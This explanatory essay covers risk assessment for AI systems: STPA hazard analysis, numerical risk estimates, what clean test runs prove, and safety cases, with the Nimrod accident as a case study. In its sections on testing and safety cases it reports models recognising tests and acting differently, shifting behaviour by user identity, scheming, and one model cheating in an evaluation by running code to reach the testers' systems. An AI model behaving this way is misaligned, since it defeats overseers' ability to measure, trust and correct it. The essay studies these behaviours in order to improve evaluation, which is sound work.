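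In the last stage, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe command could come about. The patient's April refill is one, and it leads to a requirement that the AI ask about pregnancy again before every refill. For the late suspension, the analysts might imagine an employee who reads about a severe reaction but has no authority to stop the service. The manager with that authority hesitates because the company is about to present its results to investors. The company could respond by letting its medical staff suspend prescribing without needing permission.

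In a third scenario, the physicians approve several hundred sound prescriptions and then start to approve new ones within seconds. Their agreement with the AI rises, so the company concludes that the AI has improved and asks them to check fewer cases. The company could detect this by slipping deliberately wrong prescriptions into the physicians' queue and counting how many they catch.

### What STPA added in a study of frontier AI

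In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) tried the method on a published outline of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The analysis focused on one loss, the theft of the company's secrets, and traced four unsafe commands to their possible causes.

Several of those causes were organisational rather than technical. Staff who noticed a theft in progress might delay a shutdown because of commercial pressure, and security employees might lack the authority to insist on one. The agent might persuade the person checking its work that harmful code was safe, with nobody reviewing that person's decisions. A safety command might also fail without anyone checking whether it had worked. The safety case had not made these points explicit.

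This is modest evidence for STPA. The safety case was a deliberately incomplete sketch, so any careful review would probably have found gaps. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have revealed the same causes. The study also did not examine a real company's system, and no second team spent the same amount of time using a different method.

Mylius also cites a pilot at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of an existing service. Judging by the defects they found, an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This estimate concerns ordinary software, and John Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, also co-wrote Google's account. Still, the small effort involved weakens the objection that STPA is too slow for a fast-moving company. Mylius recommends that AI companies run a similar trial, in which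 one or two people analyse a single threat model and compare the results with the hazards the company already knew about.

### Signs of a weak analysis

A company may search only for the risks already on its list. Nine of the twelve companies in the survey by Stelling and colleagues monitored two to four kinds of risk, and only three scored above 10% for explaining what they had left out. None committed to updating its threat models with what people hired to attack its systems discover. Outsiders can tell this is happening when an incident fits none of the listed categories, or when the list stays the same for years as the models change.

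For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic considered eight routes by which an AI acting against its developers' intentions could lead to catastrophe, two more than for an earlier model. The new routes run through other AI developers and major governments. thezvi takes the additions as a sign that the list is still incomplete. Anthropic's argument about this danger in its *Risk Report* (2026) rests partly on the claim that "Threat modeling is sufficient". That is a large claim, but Anthropic states it separately, which gives reviewers something definite to challenge.

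Some frameworks set thresholds without explaining how crossing them could lead to harm. Stelling and colleagues found that only Meta and xAI had published concrete threat scenarios. One of Meta's scenarios describes a fully automated break-in to a well-protected company network, and links it to an ability to solve complex hacking exercises as reliably as a professional. Readers can dispute that link because Meta states it. If a framework refers only to "meaningful uplift", they cannot tell who would use the ability or what else that person would need to cause harm.

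Invented probabilities are harder to recognise because they look the same as measured ones. A figure is suspect if it has no source and no range, or if it stays the same when the evidence changes. NVIDIA defines risk as likelihood times severity times observability, much like the scoring in failure mode and effects analysis. Stelling and colleagues saw no apparent connection between this formula and particular scenarios.

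A company may also leave its analysis unchanged after something goes wrong, but Anthropic made at least two corrections in August 2026. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), security incidents involving its models led it to raise its rating of the risk that AI would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low".

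The other correction concerned biological weapons. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company downgraded its February verdict because of the gap in filtering, which had lasted 11 months. Analysts who think of attackers as customers can easily overlook contractors. With STPA, they would have had to ask where the filter was not running, and might have found the gap earlier.

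### Whether to put numbers on the risks

AI companies lack failure records like those for a reactor's pumps, so they mostly estimate risk in words, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. The few numerical estimates tend to come from experts' judgement. Mylius argues that qualitative judgement may be the better method when data are scarce and the worst events have no precedent. Anthropic lists several aspects of biological risk that remain hard to quantify, including practical laboratory skill and the difficulty of obtaining materials.

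Opponents of numerical risk estimates also worry about how people use them. A board that reads "one in ten million" may stop asking questions, even if the figure began as one expert's guess. A company that wants to release a model can keep adjusting its guesses until the total estimated risk falls below the limit.

But describing risk in words also causes problems. When Anthropic introduced its risk reports in February 2026, it announced that they would "quantify risk". Many headings in the August report instead use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". Suppose a disaster requires three events, each of which a report describes as "unlikely". A reader who takes "unlikely" to mean 30% gets a probability of 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), while one who takes it to mean 5% gets 0.0125%. The two readers may believe they agree even though their estimates differ by a factor of 216.

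A risk described only in words cannot be compared with a numerical tolerance. In any case, no company in the survey by Stelling and colleagues had set a tolerance that combined severity with probability. For example, xAI defined catastrophic misuse as causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but set no maximum probability for it.

Analysts can reduce false precision by giving ranges. In the fraud example, suppose each group makes between 150 and 250 attempts, between 2.5% and 3.5% of them succeed, and anywhere from none to all of the blocked attempts move to another tool. With the 80% filter, yearly losses could then range from $1.5 million to $17.5 million. A computer can draw a value from each range, calculate the losses, repeat this thousands of times and count how often they exceed the $4 million limit. The count still depends on the ranges and on how likely the analysts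 think each value is, but critics can see those choices and try others.

The developer can also use the ranges to decide what to investigate next. If it learned that exactly half of the blocked attempts moved elsewhere, the range of possible losses would shrink to between $4.5 million and $10.5 million, and it would know that losses were over the limit even without better figures for anything else. If it instead learned the exact number of attempts and the exact success rate, losses could still be anywhere from $2.4 million to $12 million, so it could not tell whether it had met the limit.

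The case for estimating risk numerically is therefore strong for harms that happen often. Banks record frauds and clinics record side effects, so a developer could check its estimates against those records within months. For a weapon that nobody has yet built with AI's help, a developer can use numerical estimates to decide which step in the threat model deserves most attention, but cannot use them to establish that the risk is below one in ten million a year.

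Even then, some parts of the estimate can be checked. A company could predict how many people will get past its weapons filters in the next three months, publish the prediction and later report the count. Several accurate predictions would give outsiders some reason to trust its analysts, although the count would leave out anyone who got past the filters unnoticed.

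## Working out how much the tests show

If nobody has got past a company's filters in 100 attempts, that is weak evidence that the filters work. If nobody has in 100,000 attempts, the evidence is much stronger, and we can work out how much stronger with a short calculation.

### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose a system fails each test with the same probability *p*, and no result affects another. It then passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that fails 10% of the time would pass 20 tests in a row about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), so passing 20 tests does not rule out a 10% failure rate.

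Statisticians commonly rule out a failure rate if it would produce *n* clean tests in a row less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out, *p*, satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* clean tests, a company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

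| Clean tests | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 |
| 3 million | One in a million |

If the first 100 patients in Utah's acne pilot all get suitable prescriptions, up to three in every 100 later patients could still get an unsuitable one. The free assistant described in the first section needs safeguards that fail at most once in a million attempts. If 1,000 test attacks all fail, that supports an upper limit of three successful attacks in 1,000, which is 3,000 times the allowed rate.

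A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. With 30,000 tests, the limit goes from one in 10,000 to about one in 6,300.

The tests also have to be independent. If a company writes 300 questions and rewords each one 100 times, it has 30,000 tests, but the system may treat all the versions of a question alike. In the worst case, the company has only 300 independent results, which give a limit of 1%.

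Selective reporting can mislead even more. Suppose a company tests 14 filters, each of which misses 3% of attacks, by running 100 attacks against each. There is about a 50% chance that at least one filter will catch all 100 by luck. If the company releases that filter and publishes only its result, readers will think it better than the other 13.

### One failure in a billion hours

It would take about 3 billion test hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years, to show that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Testing 100 copies at once would cut this to 3,400 years.

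In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

Fixing each fault as it appears and projecting the improvement forward still requires impractically long tests, because each remaining fault shows up more rarely than the one before. Butler and Finelli tried this method with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. At that pace, it would need 23 fixes to reach the target. For the six programs, finding just the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

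Testing is feasible for systems that receive few inputs and run quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to reach the same target in about 16 months. Many AI services are closer to this case than to an autopilot. A prescribing program may see a few patients an hour, and its developer can run thousands of simulated patients overnight. But Butler and Finelli point out that someone must also decide whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it. If a physician needs five minutes to check a prescription, checking 30,000 would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

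Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. They argued that if we know only that a program has run for some time without failing, it has an even chance of running that long again without failing. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and we would have to observe a billion hours without failure before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion.

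They also showed that the returns from testing diminish quickly. In one military-style command and control system, reaching the 130th failure took nearly 12 times as much testing as reaching the 40th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the common faults early and are left with the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

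The problem is milder for self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

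Less serious accidents are common enough to measure. Kalra and Paddock conclude that a few million miles could show whether cars meet acceptable standards for crashes and injuries. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, Thomas (2016) adds that the cars must face the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers. A million miles on dry motorways would reveal little about how the cars drive on icy streets.

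### What engineers add to the tests

Safety engineers can't test for long enough, so they also rely on evidence about how a system was built. They trust a simple design more than a complicated one, and a small change to a proven product more than a new product. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler advise keeping the number of interacting parts low enough for engineers to analyse.

A good record is weaker evidence than people tend to think. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all of its *n* past projects. Someone with no other information should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, that chance is 11/12, so the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short.

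Engineers can combine such evidence with test results using Bayesian reasoning. They state how confident they are before the tests, then update that figure based on the results. In the conservative version, they commit only to what they can justify and assume the worst about everything else.

For example, suppose a company wants 95% confidence that its software fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Tests alone would require about 3,000 clean results. But suppose the design and reviews have already made an assessor 90% sure that the software fails at most once in 10,000 uses. The assessor assumes that good software fails at exactly that rate, and that bad software fails only just more than once in 1,000 uses, which makes it as hard as possible to detect. Good software would then pass 830 tests in a row 92% of the time, and bad software 44% of the time. After 830 clean tests, the assessor's confidence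 that the software is good is

(0.9 × 0.92) ÷ (0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.44) ≈ 95%.

The company has saved more than 2,000 tests, but only if it was justified in starting out 90% sure. An assessor who started out 50% sure would need about 3,300 clean tests, so the design evidence would have saved nothing. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues for this approach over Kalra and Paddock's, because nobody develops a car without taking precautions that justify some confidence before it is driven. However, the method cannot close a very large gap between the testing done and the reliability claimed. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an engineer who wants to expect a million hours without failure after testing for 1,000 essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

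Another approach is diversity. Separate teams write different versions of a program, so that a failure in one does no harm unless another fails too. If each of three versions failed once in a million runs and the failures were independent, two would fail together about three times in a trillion runs.

However, the failures are not independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini say this is partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

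The same thing could happen with two filters on an AI assistant. Suppose 2% of dangerous questions are hard to recognise, perhaps because they are in a rare language. Each filter misses half of the hard questions and none of the others, so each misses 1% overall. If a quarter of the hard questions get past both filters, that is one in 200 of all dangerous questions. This is 50 times the one in 10,000 that a developer would expect from multiplying the two filters' miss rates.

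The second filter is still worth having, since it halves the number of misses. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, likewise see clear evidence that diversity improves reliability somewhat. But the developer has to measure how often both filters fail together, and the original problem returns when those failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli describe two software versions that fail together 1,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, yet testers could run them for a century and probably never see a shared failure.

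Often the best solution is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft British nuclear guidance from 1991 that did not let anyone assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 tests without a failure can support that figure, and other safety equipment has to provide the rest of the protection. For an AI agent, a simple program that checks its commands could do this. Yet none of the corporate or national frameworks that Bloomfield and Rushby examined in 2024 mentioned such guards, diversity or layered defences.

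### Why tests of AI show less than the formula suggests

The 3/*n* limit applies to the system the company tested, on the kind of inputs it used. For AI, both can be different after release.

People ask questions that test writers do not think of. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, studied how people find out whether they are talking to an AI. Only 31% asked directly. Others asked about personal experiences, proposed a video call or requested a cupcake recipe to see whether they would get one. Machine-written questions for the same purpose were much less varied. So a model could answer "Are you an AI?" honestly 30,000 times and still mislead most of the people who wanted to know.

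Attackers make the difference larger because they look for the inputs that fail. Suppose a filter has stopped 1,000 random attacks but actually misses three in 1,000, the most this result allows. Someone who makes 1,000 varied attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰), and can then reuse whatever worked. So testers often measure how long it takes to break a safeguard instead of how often it fails. In December 2025 the UK government reported that AISI's testers needed several hours to find a general way round one model's safety rules, compared with minutes for the previous generation, an improvement of about 40-fold. The testers still found some way past every system they tried.

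Updates also reduce the value of old results. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could be than the original. Strictly, the count of clean tests starts again from zero after each change. A developer can rerun the old tests automatically, but those tests become less informative if engineers have adjusted the model to pass them.

Tests of dangerous abilities can also err by making a model look weaker than it is. If a model solves a hard problem on 10% of its attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will report a 10% success rate. A user who allows ten, and can recognise a correct solution, will get one 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Better instructions, more computing time and extra training can raise the figure further. Anthropic reported this kind of error in the October 2024 review, where it admitted omitting basic techniques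 from some evaluations.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, which may lead it to behave differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in one real conversation in 100 but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises all 30,000 of a company's tests, the company will see no misbehaviour and report a rate below one in 10,000. The true rate is 100 times higher, and running more tests of the same sort would only make the company more confident of the wrong figure.

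Models have been able to recognise many tests for some time. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study by the MATS research programme and Apollo Research, which used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. The best models distinguished tests from real use almost as well as people did, although The Decoder reports that they tended to overestimate the chance of a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its evaluators "I think you're testing me" during a test of political flattery, though the evaluators called that test "somewhat clumsy".

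A model may also respond to who is asking. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study of this with Transluce, a research organisation that examines AI systems. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which shows the model the user's email address. They gave the model the same questions under 280 identities, in four groups of 70:

- well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers;
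- invented people with the same employers;
- celebrities from outside AI;
- invented members of the American public, as a baseline.

The model had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving difficult problems, grade answers and respond to requests that were close to harmful. Each task had about 100 questions, and none of them depended on the user's identity.

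Claude's average confidence that it would act as it had just said was 1.4 percentage points lower with well-known AI people than with the public. Its estimated chance of solving the hard problems was 1.5 points lower, and its grades out of 10 were 0.11 points lower. The invented colleagues produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so the employer accounted for only part of the effect.

These averages are small, but some individual names had much larger effects. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests with suspicion, and gave substantive help 8.1 points more often. For the linguist Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14 points and substantive help fell by 13. Zhong and colleagues stress that these results reflect what models have learned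 to associate with a name and are not evidence about the person.

Askell's name also lowered the confidence of 22 of 24 models from six families, and the drop was statistically significant in 16 of them. In a repeat of the full experiment on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, safety researchers again dominated the top of the ranking, but Askell came 45th. A developer therefore cannot fix the problem by checking a short list of names that mattered for another model.

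The study supports only limited conclusions. It mostly measured the model's answers to set questions, such as how confident it was, rather than its performance on important tasks. On average, the well-known people in AI did not get fewer outright refusals. In small trials, the researchers saw no effect on some tasks with fairly clear right answers, so tests of whether a model can solve a problem may be less vulnerable than tests of how it treats a request.

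Even so, many safety tests use made-up people and companies, and shifts this large are a problem for anyone who wants precise results. Thirty thousand tests without a failure are supposed to show that the failure rate is at most 0.01%. If changing the name on the account can shift a model's behaviour by several percentage points, a company has little reason to trust such a low limit for users unlike its testers.

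Reading the model's written reasoning would not have revealed the cause. In the main experiment, fewer than 1% of the responses that Zhong and colleagues checked mentioned who the user was, and only 1.5% mentioned a possible test. The shift in confidence remained when they turned the reasoning off. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), oversight in general is becoming harder because several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI are weakening.

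### "No dangerous ability found"

When a company tests its model for dangerous abilities and finds none, how much this shows about the model depends on how likely the tests were to find such an ability if the model had one.

Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model could help design a weapon. If the tests would detect such an ability 80% of the time, a negative result lowers the chance to about 5% (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8)). If they would detect it only 30% of the time, a negative result lowers the chance only to about 15%. The company could publish the same sentence, "we found no dangerous ability", in both cases.

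A company should estimate how often its tests miss what they are meant to detect. It could train harmless hidden skills into copies of the model and see whether testers who know nothing about them find them. If the testers find eight out of ten, a negative result on the real model is much stronger evidence than if they find three. AISI similarly checked a program that detects cheating by models against cases that people had identified by hand. It still describes its counts of cheating as lower limits because the program may miss some cases.

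Testers can also reduce the chance that they miss a dangerous ability. They can test a version of the model that does not refuse requests, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. They can give it the tools and time that a capable attacker would have, or train it on the task. If the model still fails at easy steps of the dangerous task, that is better evidence that it lacks the ability than failure at the whole task, which one badly written instruction could cause. To check for evaluation awareness, they can compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. None of these checks proves that the ability is absent, but each removes a specific explanation for why the testers might have missed it.

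It is also possible to read too much into a failure found in a test, because it may never happen in use. Anthropic advises caution about the failure rates from its own automated search for bad behaviour, since the search deliberately looked for situations in which models fail. The company asks whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model would behave the same way there.

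### What imperfect tests are good for

Defenders of testing can fairly reply that most decisions do not depend on a rate of one in a billion. A few hundred realistic cases are enough to reject a prescribing program that gets one patient in 20 wrong. Tests are also much better at disproving a strong claim than at proving one. Suppose a developer claims that a filter fails once in a million attacks. If that were true, the chance of any failure in 1,000 random attacks would be about one in 1,000, so a single failure would be strong evidence against the claim.

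Tests can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for. AISI once set up a hacking test incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. It did no damage, but one case is enough to show that the behaviour is possible.

Comparisons need less precision than absolute figures. If one filter misses 30 of 1,000 attacks and another misses three of the same 1,000, the second is probably better, even if real attackers would get past both more often. The ranking is less reliable when the testers developed their attacks against one of the systems. Anthropic warns that differences between models in its search may arise partly because it did not find the situation most likely to make a particular model fail. In AISI's study of whether models admit to being AIs, the context and the wording of the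 question mattered more than the choice of model, so a ranking based on one wording could easily have changed with another.

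## Writing and challenging the safety case

A developer with 30,000 clean test results still has to explain why they show that its system is safe enough to release. It does so in a safety case, which, unlike a safety framework, makes a claim about one system in one operating context. Buhl and colleagues say the case must argue that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk, which a collection of test reports does not do by itself.

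The developer carries the burden of proof. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, which guides operators of British military aircraft, compares a safety case to a defence lawyer's argument, except that the aircraft is not presumed safe. A lawyer has to explain to the jury why the documents clear the client, not just hand them over. Usually the developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to make a decision.

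A safety case can also fill in what a framework leaves vague. If a developer's framework commits it only to "sufficient" safeguards, the developer has to explain in each model's safety case why that model's safeguards are sufficient.

### A small safety case

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to read incoming letters and add each one to the right patient's record. The developer might write the following safety case. All the figures are invented for this example.

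- Top claim: the agent is acceptably safe for filing letters at this hospital.
- Context: version 2 of the agent, the hospital's current records system, and 2,000 letters a day. "Acceptably safe" means a chance below one in 1,000 a year that the agent seriously harms a patient.
- Argument: the agent could harm patients by destroying their records, but it has no means of doing so, and the hospital could restore the records anyway.
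  - Sub-claim: the agent cannot delete or overwrite anything in a record.
    - Evidence: the permissions on its account, and a test in which the database refused all 5,000 of its attempts to delete something.
    - Assumption: nobody gives the agent a staff password.
  - Sub-claim: the hospital could restore a lost record within a day.
    - Evidence: the backup logs, and a drill in which staff restored 200 records.
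    - Assumption: the agent cannot reach the backups.

Someone who disagrees with this case can point to the line they dispute. The hospital can also see which conditions it has to maintain. If it buys a new records system, the context has changed and the developer must repeat the deletion test.

Some evidence is good only while people keep checking it. In the Military Aviation Authority's example, pilots' logbooks help show that the pilots are in practice, but only if supervisors check the logbooks every month. Similarly, someone has to keep checking that nobody has changed the list of the agent's permissions.

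Large safety cases are hard to follow as text, so engineers often draw them as diagrams. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the claims are "goals", the reasoning that connects a goal to its sub-goals is a "strategy", and the test results and documents at the bottom are "solutions". Separate boxes hold the context and assumptions. The claims-arguments-evidence form is named after its three main kinds of box. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

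Both notations are meant to make the author write down why the evidence supports a claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example for frontier AI in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. Such a diagram shows that somebody ran tests, but not why passing them would rule out every new kind of attack.

### Three arguments for frontier AI

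Most proposed safety cases for frontier AI argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards prevent harm, or that the model will not try to cause it. Buhl and colleagues describe all three. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) groups the arguments similarly and adds a fourth for much more powerful systems, which relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust.

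| Argument | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | Experts' reasons for the list of dangerous abilities, thorough tests for each one, and a forecast of how far users could improve the model | An ability that the tests missed or the list left out, or a new tool that supplies what the model lacks |
| Safeguards prevent the harm | Attacks by skilled outsiders, and checks that the safeguards run wherever people use the model | A new attack, stolen weights, or a group of users without the safeguards |
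| The model does not attempt the harm | Records of its training, its behaviour in tests and ordinary use, and studies of its internal workings | A model that recognises tests, or a situation unlike any it has met before |

The argument from inability is the simplest, and it holds even against malicious users, because they cannot get help that the model is unable to give. Buhl and colleagues used it in their 2024 sketch of a safety case, but it stops working as models improve. In August 2026, OpenAI could not make this argument about cyberattacks for Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical abilities.

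If a model has a dangerous capability, its developer can base the safety case on safeguards, but it then has to show that they are in place as well as strong. However good Anthropic's weapons filters were, an argument based on them would have failed for its contractors, whose conversations went unfiltered for 11 months.

The argument that a model will not attempt harm is the hardest to support, because the model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Feakins and colleagues mention work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. Even a 1% rate would mean 10,000 cases in a million similar situations, so a developer would need safeguards against the remaining cases.

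A developer can use different arguments for different dangers. It might argue that its model cannot design a new pathogen, and that safeguards stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. For models with much more dangerous abilities, Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make an adequate safety case.

### Whether these cases come too late

A developer can make all three arguments about a finished model. Feakins and colleagues criticised this focus on finished models in March 2026, noting that Clymer and colleagues concentrate on deployment decisions and apply a safety case to a set "deployment window". In older industries, engineers start the case at the beginning of a project and update it until they retire the system. If a developer first looks for hazards when the model is ready to sell, it can still add a filter, but changing the training data is expensive by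 then.

Feakins and colleagues also think the proposals define hazards too narrowly. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much harm. If so, a developer could ignore the small incidents that might have warned it of a large one.

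Their alternative follows ordinary safety engineering. The developer identifies hazards, removes those it can and makes the others less likely or less severe. It records every hazard in a hazard log and documents the remaining risk. A named "risk owner" then accepts that risk or funds more work. In one of their examples, the training data is too large for the developer to remove all the information about weapons, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because refusals are imperfect, it also adds further safety training. The risk owner must also accept that training on people's preferences can make a model more likely to flatter them.

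The resulting safety case uses Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Its top goal is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". The level below covers two hazardous events: help with weapons and a model that deceives its developers. For each event, the case sets out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

This is only an illustration, and because its evidence comes from published research on various systems, it does not show that any one of them is safe. The paper also leaves a problem unresolved. If a model had even a tiny chance of ending humanity, multiplying that chance by the severity would seem to give an infinite risk. Feakins and colleagues suggest the cost test from British nuclear licensing. But if the harm is infinite, no cost of reducing the risk is grossly disproportionate, so the test would never permit release.

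There are also good reasons to write a safety case for deployment. A board or regulator can still refuse to release the model at that point, and needs an argument about the model that exists. Outsiders can test a finished model, but they mostly have to take the company's word for how it made decisions during training. And if a model cannot help with a weapon, its history matters little to that claim.

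The approach is also less narrow than the criticism suggests. Buhl and colleagues use deployment as their main example but write that a case could also inform the decision to begin training. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Clymer and colleagues allow for this too. But they object to other researchers' proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case" because it would split up decisions that affect one another.

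Feakins and colleagues have the stronger argument on timing. A case written for release could not have helped Anthropic decide in November 2026 whether to start training its next model, and it would come too late if a model did harm inside the company before release. A developer could answer much of their criticism by starting the deployment case before training, when most of the evidence is missing, and adding evidence as the work proceeds.

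### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

In the executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air pipe. Designers had created the danger in stages, by fitting the pipe (about 1969), extending the hot-air system (about 1979) and adding permanent refuelling equipment (about 1989). According to the Military Aviation Authority, the pipe and the valve that released the fuel were both working as designed, so this was the kind of accident STPA looks for.

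The aircraft had a recent safety case, which British regulations had required since 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the review's finding that the work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000.

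The Military Aviation Authority lists several of its errors.

| Stated in the safety case | True of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system to detect and put out fires protected the area | The area had no such system |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation covered the hot pipes | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
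| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

The people who flew and repaired the aircraft could have corrected these statements. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave reported that nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped write the case and very few people there knew it existed.

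The reviewers had several chances to find the problem. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the fire hazard from the hot pipe was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left this way at the handover meetings in 2004. But the ministry's team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated the fire risk "tolerable".

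Haddon-Cave traces these failures to a shared belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, since a fleet that suffers a fatal fire once every 40 years on average still has almost an even chance of going 30 years without one. The belief also gave people a reason to treat the safety case as paperwork, because they thought they already knew its conclusion.

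Even so, Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. He concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risks and prevented the accident. He recommended that the armed forces write their own cases, keep them short and give maintainers and operators a major role. He also wanted to call them "risk cases", so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry later considered and rejected risk cases, and the Military Aviation Authority still uses the old name.

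The new name probably mattered less than the advice he took from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety researchers at the University of York. They recommended arguing that "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe", and listing where more work was needed. The Nimrod's open hazards would then have been in the argument itself, where anyone reading it for approval would have come across them.

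Haddon-Cave gave a similar warning about GSN. He had seen diagrams several yards long and thought people took false comfort from their complexity. Such a diagram begins with the goal of showing that something is safe, so its author can easily work backwards from that conclusion.

### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks this would happen at AI companies too. He objects that writing safety cases would harm researchers' thinking because their job would be to argue that a model is safe. They may run the test most likely to support the argument, or stop looking for evidence once they have enough to write the case. Greenblatt would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence.

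Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case does collect evidence throughout development about what could go wrong. In their view, Greenblatt's criticism applies to cases that a developer writes at the end to justify a decision, and safety engineers have long made the same criticism.

This answers only part of the objection. Experienced organisations in an industry familiar with the method wrote the Nimrod safety case, and they still wrote what they expected to find. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

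A better reply is that somebody has to draw a conclusion from the evidence anyway. If a company releases a model after testing it, its managers have decided that the results were good enough, whether or not they wrote down why. A written argument at least lets other people find any mistakes in their reasoning. Greenblatt's point is a good reason to have people other than the writers challenge the case, and to be suspicious of a company whose safety cases have never led it to delay or change a product.

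### Recording doubts

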